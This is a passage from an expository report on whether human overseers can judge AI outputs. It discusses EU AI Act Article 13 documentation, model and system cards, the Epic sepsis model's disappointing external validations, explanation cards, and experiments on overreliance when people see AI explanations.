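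The work also takes specialists a long time. A graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after the software simplifies it, and Lindsey and colleagues say their own viewing program takes practice to use. The forum post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* calls manual analysis the bottleneck and proposes software to group the features automatically, but demonstrates it on only two examples about capital cities.

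Each graph explains one token of one answer. Even if a specialist has confirmed by intervention why the model ranked one applicant second, the recruiter would need another graph and another set of tests to learn why it ranked another applicant third. Lindsey and colleagues add that their medical example does not justify trusting a model's answers to medical questions without a human expert.

Probes are the most likely exception, because a provider can train one once and run it on every case. Smith and colleagues expect that probes could already monitor for unsafe behaviour with little computation. If a hiring tool's provider has access to the model's weights, it might use a probe to flag CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model. The recruiter wouldn't have to understand activations, but to know how far to trust a flag, she would need the probe's error rates and the share of such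 CVs among her applicants.

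## Instructions for use, model cards and system cards

To know how far to trust a probe's flags, a recruiter needs someone else to have measured and recorded its error rates. Overseers depend on others for much other information too, such as the scale a score is on, the people the provider tested the system on and the cases it handles badly. Providers put this information in documents, including the instructions for use, whose contents the AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems.

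### The contents of Article 13(3)

The table compares each item in the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 13(3) with the overseer's four questions about an output: what it means, how reliable it is in this case, which details produced it, and what would have changed it.

| Item | What the instructions must contain | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | None, but the overseer learns whom to ask |
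| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Meaning |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Reliability |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Reliability |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output | Which details; what would have changed it |
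| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups | Reliability |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | Reliability |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output | Meaning, and possibly the other three |
| (c) | Changes to the system that the provider determined in advance | Meaning and reliability after an update |
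| (d) | Oversight measures, including technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs | Depends on the measures |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Reliability over time |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | Reliability, judged from past cases |

Instructions for use must state the overall accuracy of every system. Information that would help an overseer judge a single case, such as performance by group or the means of explaining an output, is required only "when appropriate" or "where applicable". A bank's provider could therefore give useful information about applicants in general but little about applicants like the one the bank refused. These qualifiers don't make this information optional, though. If the system can produce explanations, the instructions must describe that capability.

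Besides a test result, item (b)(ii) also requires the provider to state the accuracy "which can be expected" and any foreseeable circumstances that may change it. For example, a provider that tested its credit model almost entirely on salaried employees should warn the bank that the figures may not hold for the self-employed.

Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be concise, complete and comprehensible to deployers. It is difficult to be both concise and complete about a complicated system. The deployer is the bank, so the instructions can meet the comprehensibility requirement if the bank's risk department understands them, even if the employee who reviews refusals never opens them. That employee then depends on his training.

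### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Researchers proposed standard documents for AI well before the Act. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell and colleagues at Google, introduced the model card, a short description of a trained model. According to *AID-RT*, which proposes a version for radiotherapy, the original template covers the model's details, training and evaluation data, and performance. Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet, which explains a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method. A model card can help an overseer judge a model's reliability, and a datasheet can help her recognise a case unlike those the model learned from.

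Companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish a system card with a new model to report their own tests of what it can do and how safely it behaves. The findings on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought and the audits of Claude's internal workings appeared in system cards. A long system card may still contain nothing about ranking CVs, because it covers the model and not the many products that other companies build with it.

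### From many cases to one

All these documents describe how a system performs over many cases, while the overseer has to judge one. Suppose the provider reports that the bank's system is right about 90% of applicants in their thirties and 75% of applicants with less than $5,000 in their accounts, and the refused applicant belongs to both groups. Neither figure gives the system's accuracy for people in both, which could be higher than 90% or lower than 75%. Reporting on more subgroups would help only up to a point, because the subgroups soon contain too few people to measure accuracy reliably.

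The figures also depend on which cases the provider chose for its tests, what it counted as a correct prediction, and when it compared predictions with outcomes. An overseer who doesn't know these choices can misread an accurate figure, as happened with a model for predicting sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system.

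| | Epic's development and tests | Michigan validation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 405,000 encounters at three health systems, 2013–2015 | 38,455 hospitalisations at one health system, 2018–2019 |
| What counted as sepsis | Cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis | Federal surveillance criteria combined with diagnostic codes and clinical signs |
| AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News) gives the size of Epic's dataset, and *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (Healthcare Innovation) gives its origin. The model's AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan's evaluation is not far above 0.5, the score for random guessing.

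At Michigan Medicine, Epic's sepsis model raised an alert at a score of 6 or more, which was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations studied. The model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, so 12% of the alerts were right. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33%. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning is most valuable.

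The difference came from how Epic defined sepsis, not from a miscalculation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Its figure therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A nurse who read "0.76 to 0.83" would more likely take it as a measure of how well the model could warn her of sepsis that nobody had noticed.

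Secrecy is only part of the explanation. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied to the study that customers could see the model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures. But a hospital needed to know how Epic had defined and timed the outcome, and to realise why that mattered. Article 13 requires the provider to state the accuracy metrics against which it tested the system, but doesn't mention the definition of the outcome. A careful provider would include a definition of sepsis anyway, because an AUROC for sepsis means little without one.

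Later studies found that the model's performance also depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, based on figures obtained from that study's researchers. A single figure in a manual would have misled staff at hospitals at one end of that range or the other.

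The timing problem was worse than the first validation suggested. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests. Much of its apparent skill may have come from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three models, including the one for sepsis, performed below the range Epic had reported. A fourth, which predicts whether a patient's condition will deteriorate, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with the 0.80 Epic reported. A developer's figures can therefore be close to a model's performance elsewhere, but a hospital can't know in advance which ones will be.

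### What a score means after local tuning

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can fine-tune on past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had all tuned the model. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

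| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and these results are in line with Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers got Epic's figure from an online meeting with two people from the company.

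The second row matters most to an overseer. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A nurse who changed jobs would have to relearn what a score means, and she couldn't learn it from the provider's general instructions. The hospital itself has to measure how scores relate to outcomes and tell its staff what it finds, yet Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally.

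The share of correct alerts can also be misread. In Oregon, 26% of the patients whose score crossed the threshold later met the criteria for sepsis during their stay, but only about 2% of the individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse looking at a new alert might want the first number to plan the patient's care, or the second to decide whom to see first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the validation literature for often evaluating such models only once per patient, for instance by the highest score.

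These figures also don't cover every patient. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, so they had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the instructions don't mention this, a nurse could be reassured by a low early score that isn't meant to be used.

### What regulators' summaries leave out

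Hospitals can also consult the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes about devices it allows on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reporting for 691 devices. The reporting omitted the study design for 323 devices (46.7%), the demographic make-up of the patients for 660 (95.5%) and the size of the training sample for more than half. It included data from randomised trials for only six devices and patient outcomes for three.

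A clinician who reads that a device is 94% accurate, without knowing which patients it was tested on, is in the same position as the nurse with the sepsis score. The review shows how little an outsider could check. It doesn't establish what users receive, because manufacturers may give hospitals more information than they publish.

Filling the gaps in documentation may not be enough. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give readers few ways to assess the device, though they say this hypothesis still needs testing. The sepsis model gives it some support, since a precise AUROC was available but the obvious reading of it was wrong.

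### Systems built on another company's model

The provider of the recruiter's tool didn't develop the language model inside it. The provider still has to write the instructions for use, but depends on the model's developer for much of the information in them.

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format of inputs and outputs, the licence and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include error rates, calibration or performance by group, and the developer may protect its trade secrets.

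The two parts of the rule leave room for dispute. The provider of the hiring tool could argue that it can't state its system's accuracy, as Article 13 requires, unless the developer discloses how often the model makes mistakes. The developer could answer that it never tested the model on CVs, and that accuracy depends on the prompt and data the tool uses. The developer has the better argument on accuracy. Even a model's confidence in the same answer can change greatly with the prompt, so a figure from the developer's tests would be a poor guide to the finished tool's accuracy. The provider has to test the finished tool on CVs like those its customers receive.

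Such tests may not reveal which kinds of CV the model saw in training, in which case the provider can't tell the recruiter which applicants are unusual for the model. The developer may also update the model after the provider has finished testing. Article 13(3)(c) covers only changes that the tool's provider determined in advance. Advance notice of other changes would have to come from the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider and the developer.

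For many open-weight models, the provider has no right to this documentation. Article 53(2) exempts models under free and open-source licences if their weights and information on their architecture and use are public, unless they pose systemic risk. The provider usually gets a model card instead, which *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the main way to pass information about open models to their users.

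### How complete are published model cards?

Almost every popular open model has a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the platform Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 498 had cards, though the cards varied widely in quality and structure.

A model can have a card and still be poorly documented. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined the cards of 500 models by hand. About 81% lacked all the expected details about the model, 80% contained nothing specific about training, and 74% had no information about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) seems to contradict this, since over 90% of the 100 cards it reviewed included evaluation metrics. The two studies used different samples and criteria, which is a reason to distrust any general percentage for "complete" model cards. More than 80% of the cards in *AI Transparency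 Atlas* had nothing on interpretability, the subject closest to the overseer's task.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), the largest audit, was automated. It scored 97,940 AI bills of materials (standardised inventories of a model and its components) that software had generated from Hugging Face repositories. The average score was 54 out of 100. Basic information about components was usually present, but model-card documentation was the weakest category, with average coverage of 19.5%. Software can miss information that a person would find in ordinary prose, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

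Closed models are not well documented either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies on the information they make public. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Companies that mainly sell to businesses scored considerably higher than those that mainly serve consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the index also scored higher. The scores therefore partly measure the effort companies put into reporting, and a company may hold information that it hasn't published.

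*Model Hubs and Beyond* found that some well-documented models performed well and others didn't. A thorough card is therefore not a sign of a good model, and an employer choosing a tool for its recruiters shouldn't go by the length of the documentation.

None of these audits tested whether readers understood the documents, and research on that question appears scarce. *Transparency in healthcare AI* comes closer by comparing the EU's transparency provisions with what users of health technology need to know. But users can still misunderstand what a score means even if the document contains everything they ask for. Testing their understanding would require giving overseers the document and some real outputs, then checking their conclusions.

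### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues try to document individual cases with explanation cards, which add test results and permitted conclusions to an explanation. Like a model card, an explanation card has a standard form, but software fills in a new one for each output.

Their loan card is for the decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset. In this tree, saving 100 Deutschmarks (DM) reverses a refusal only while the applicant has no checking account. The card states this condition and gives the applicant's lack of savings as the reason for her refusal. It adds that housing and other credits make no difference, but that a new job or another dependant may change the result. It also states that the system refuses similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM, and that they get the same advice.

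The provider combines two branches of the tree to work out who gets the same advice. Suppose a tree refuses everyone with a balance below $14,000 and approves balances from $14,000 to $20,000. The advice "add $10,000" works for balances between $4,000 and $10,000. Someone with $3,000 would still be refused, and someone with $12,000 would have $22,000, which is above the range the provider has checked. The software repeats this calculation for every feature and inserts the limits into a text template.

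The card is written for the applicant, but an overseer could use it too. A bank employee can see from it that opening a checking account would undo the approval, which he probably wouldn't have guessed, and he may want to ask the provider whether this makes sense. He cannot tell from the card whether the refusal is right, because none of the tests on it compares the model's output with actual repayments.

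The wording also needs work. "Because you do not have savings" gives the lack of savings as the reason for the decision, but having savings is one change that would reverse it, and other changes might too. The age limit appears only in the passage about similar applicants, though a 26-year-old applicant who needs a year to save the money would want to know whether it affects her.

The second example is for a doctor who uses SHAP values to examine a prediction of heart disease. According to the card, the patient's score is 0.565 and the model classifies anyone with a positive score as sick. Without this rule, many readers would take the score for a probability of 56.5%. If the score is a logit, as is usual for this type of model, the probability is about 64%.

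The card then shows age's SHAP values for the patient and the 50 most similar patients, with two dotted lines. To draw the lines, the software varies each of these patients' ages, records how the prediction changes, and plots the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot roughly as the effect of age on the prediction only if the lines are close together. The lines are based only on the patients the software tested, so another patient in the same range could still fall outside them.

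### The legal case and the limits of the cards

Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help providers meet Article 13, because they explain what produced an output and state the limits of that explanation. They link the cards to Article 13's items on explanatory capabilities and on interpreting the output. A bank could also use a card to help prepare the explanation it must give a refused applicant under Article 86.

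The argument is reasonable, but a card of this kind can't replace the instructions for use, because it exists only once there is an output to explain. It fits better among the technical measures for interpretation that item (d) requires the instructions to describe. Harmonised standards may eventually settle whether such a card is good evidence of compliance.

The format also has practical limits. Each explanation method and each use needs its own card design, and Günther and colleagues concede that cards for SHAP are inevitably more technical than those for counterfactuals. A card can include a warning that an explanation is unstable but can't make it stable, so users of a very complex model might mostly receive warnings. The loan example works partly because a decision tree's limits are easy to extract, and if the tree is small enough, the bank could show its employee the tree instead of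 a card.

Most importantly, nobody has shown that the cards prevent misreadings. Günther and colleagues haven't tested them on users, though they cite 2024 work by VanNostrand and colleagues in which lay users found counterfactuals easier to understand when these covered a region instead of a single point. That finding supports one part of the loan card, but it doesn't show that a bank employee with a queue of refusals would read four paragraphs about each, or that he would override the right ones if he did.

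## What experiments found when people were given explanations

Explanation cards remain untested, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people make decisions with help from an AI system. In a typical experiment, participants see a case and the system's recommendation, then decide. Some also see an explanation, and the researchers compare their decisions with those of the participants who don't.

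### Appropriate reliance

An overseer can accept or reject an output that is right or wrong, which gives four possible results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, name them as follows:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

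They measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Automation bias is one cause, but accepting an error isn't always a sign of bias. If the bank's system is right 95% of the time and nothing about a case looks odd, an employee who accepts a wrong refusal has still made a reasonable decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore separates outcome-graded reliance, the measure used in the table, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether accepting the output was sensible given what the person knew.

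A rise in overall accuracy can hide a fall in the number of errors people catch. Suppose the bank employee reviews 100 decisions without explanations and another 100 with them, and the system is right about 80 in each set:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs he accepts (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs he rejects (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| His correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 82 |
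| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

His accuracy rises by ten percentage points because he agrees with the system more often, but he now lets through 14 wrong decisions instead of 8. If he had accepted every output without reading it, he would have been right 80 times.

Some published gains from explanations may come only from people deferring more often to an AI that is more accurate than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations accompanied an AI's advice. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. They could have improved that much just by deferring to the AI more often. None of the eight studies found complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

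### A visible formula and a missed error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The model's prediction for nearly every apartment was the same across conditions, and only the display varied. Some participants saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight, and half of each group could see the formula.

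For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers used the guess to measure how well participants understood the model, and the final estimate to see how they used its prediction. The experiment ended with two unusual apartments to test whether participants would catch an error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

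Among the 1,250 participants in the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The model mispriced the three-bathroom apartment, and participants who saw a formula corrected this error less than those who didn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices gave very similar results.

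Two further experiments suggest that participants who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model's errors because the formula drew their attention away from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who saw a formula then corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

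The participants were laypeople, and much of the result depends on one invented apartment. In the first two experiments, seeing the formula didn't significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction for the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms. Still, the finding qualifies the case for readable models. With the *FasterRisk* scorecard, a bank employee can work out how a missing credit inquiry changes a score, but only after noticing that it's missing.

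### Explanations beside a confidence value

People who work with models professionally also misread explanations. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists misunderstood interpretability tools and trusted models too much as a result. Bansal and colleagues, who measured people's decisions, point out that earlier evidence of this kind came from people's ratings of their own trust.

The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence value, and the others also saw an explanation. Each condition had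 about 100 participants. For reviews, the software highlighted words that LIME identified as influential. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote a short argument for the recommended answer, even when that answer was wrong.

On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose to 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and was 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. In all three tasks, no form of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

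These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations generally helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made participants less accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions than the confidence value alone did. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes unaided and had learned to rely on the AI less.

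Researchers also tried presenting arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Some may have sensed that the AI was wrong without knowing the right answer.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation improved their decisions. In the beer task, 53% of participants found explanations useful when an expert had chosen the highlighted text, compared with 38% when software had, but the expert's highlights didn't lead to significantly better decisions. A bank that asks its employees whether they like the explanations on their screens will therefore learn little about whether the explanations help them catch more errors.

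Explanations don't reliably protect experts from a model's mistakes either. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians patient cases with predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and image explanations that could have exposed the bias didn't significantly reduce the harm.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

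*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an automated analysis of experiments with generative AI that the same researchers built later. Both papers report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance, measured in standard deviations.

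| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2024 result held for tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27), such as accepting or overriding a refusal. On open-ended tasks, such as writing, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant.

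The overseer's own skill made a large difference. In the 2024 data, combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments gave people AI advice that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an employer would do better to assign oversight to its most experienced staff than to whoever is available.

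The two analyses' findings about explanations seem to conflict, but neither analysis directly tests whether explanations help overseers catch wrong decisions. Both compare experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. Both also measure overall performance, so they would count the bank employee in the example above as a success, although he catches half as many wrong decisions as before.

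The 2026 finding is also provisional. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They report the link with explanations only for gains over people working alone. Those gains also tended to be larger when the AI was stronger than the person, and an explanation could then improve results just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often. The finding is some evidence that explanations from generative AI help people perform, but it doesn't show that they help people spot the AI's mistakes.

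### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people recruited online which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

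The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should help only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for every ingredient in a meal takes almost as much effort as guessing the calories yourself, but following a line through a large maze is far easier than finding the way out.

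The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Explanations made no notable difference on the small and medium mazes, but on the large ones they reduced overreliance and also raised accuracy. The other studies varied the costs and rewards:

- Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") didn't reduce it on medium mazes, because participants had to trace each step themselves.
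- When correct answers earned more money, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions.
- People attached a higher monetary value to explanations that were easier to understand, and to explanations for harder mazes.

These results contradict the view that people inevitably defer to a machine. But they depend on an unusually helpful kind of explanation, which revealed every error to anyone who looked. Nothing in a SHAP value reveals an error the way a path through a wall does. The bank employee can't tell from the number for the account balance whether the applicant would repay, however long he studies it.

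Fok and Weld make this difference the centre of their account. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and they compare it to problems in mathematics whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies accordingly:

| Results | Did the explanation allow verification? | Did the person and AI together beat both alone? |
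|---|---|---|
| 21 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation |
| 5 | Yes | Yes |

The five successes were the maze task and four kinds of question answering. In one kind of question answering, a passage from a trusted source let people confirm a fact. The failures included feature attributions for loans, criminal reoffending, fraud detection and sepsis treatment.

The pattern fits all 29 results, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and could see which studies had succeeded. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement in borderline cases. Written reasons helped with trivia and encyclopedia questions, but not with stock prices or questions about a long document. Verification can also work in only one direction. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it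 has none.

The account explains why some reasons from a language model are more useful than others. If a hiring tool writes "no evidence of the required security certificate", the recruiter can check the CV. But to check "less leadership potential than the other candidates", she has to assess all the candidates herself, which is the work the tool was meant to save her.

Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decision quality. This is true of a maze, where a valid path proves the answer regardless of how the AI found it, but not for an overseer who has to judge the grounds of a decision. For example, a recruiter can verify that an applicant's certificate is missing and still not notice that the ranking depended on the applicant's postcode.

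### Four proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people with explanations still miss errors, and the experiments support some better than others.

One reason people miss errors when given explanations is that an explanation gives reasons for the output it accompanies. If a system wrongly classifies a review as positive, it highlights the positive words, and the reader may overlook a negative ending. The results on beer reviews and LSAT questions fit this, as does the fall in agreement when participants saw arguments for two answers. But this can't be the only reason. The apartment formula was the same for every case and didn't favor a particular price, yet people who saw it corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less.

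Readers may also take detail as a sign of competence. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. The apartment experiments give this only weak support. In the first, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model (by 0.25 on a five-point scale) than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, but they didn't follow the model more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. Detail seems to have distracted people more than it impressed them. Those who saw the eight-feature formula understood the model worst and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

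The idea that checking takes too much effort has stronger support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied the effort and the reward, and overreliance changed with them. Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. When Bansal and colleagues analysed comments from people who had seen explanations, only about 5% said they had used them to validate the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they had used the highlights to read faster.

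But more time doesn't help if the overseer has no independent evidence. People who estimated apartment prices without a model were more accurate on the two-bathroom apartment than people who used one, because the model's inflated prediction hadn't influenced them. The improvement in the third apartment experiment also suggests that forming a view before seeing the output helps, although that experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

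The two better-supported causes suggest remedies other than adding more explanation, which a provider might try first. The bank could mark unusual entries, put the relevant bank statement one click away, and let its employee read the file before he sees the score. Some interventions that slow people down have drawbacks, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before they see an explanation. The forcing reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct recommendations, and they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

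### From laboratory tasks to work

Most of the experiments described here paid people recruited online a small amount to spend a short time on an unfamiliar task. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds per review and 13 minutes in total. A bank employee, by contrast, may review refusals for years, answer to a manager for mistakes and know things about applicants that the system doesn't. In the 2026 analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so studies of them may underestimate how much AI improves professionals' work.

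Other differences make real oversight harder. The simulated AI in the maze studies was wrong one time in five, often enough to keep people alert. An overseer whose system errs once in 200 cases could go for days without seeing an error. Participants in the review task also learned after every answer whether they had been right. The bank gets no feedback on the applicants it refuses, so its employee can't learn from experience which refusals to doubt.

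Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2024 that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Their results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what will happen at a particular bank or hospital. The experiments are better evidence that certain mistakes can happen and that changing the display can make them more or less common. Jabbour and colleagues' study is especially relevant because its participants were clinicians, but they worked through test cases without a patient present.

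### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) applies this kind of evidence to the law. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

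Rules that require human review assume that people can do what the rules ask. Green finds that most research suggests they can't do so reliably. He argues that the policies then do harm because the promise of human review makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions alone. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. It may use the algorithm only after the public has reviewed the justification and a democratic process has approved it. Without evidence that the oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, the agency should not use the algorithm.

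Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, take up his criticism and compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They want anyone who uses the phrase to show what effect the human has. They also infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because human-AI combinations lost performance when the AI was the stronger partner. The data don't show this, because the loss was relative to the AI alone, and people's gains over working without AI were larger when the AI was stronger (+0.74).

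Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, it makes sense to compare people who use AI with people working alone. By that standard, AI usually helps. This is a good reason to give a doctor an AI tool, but it does not show that the doctor will catch the tool's errors.

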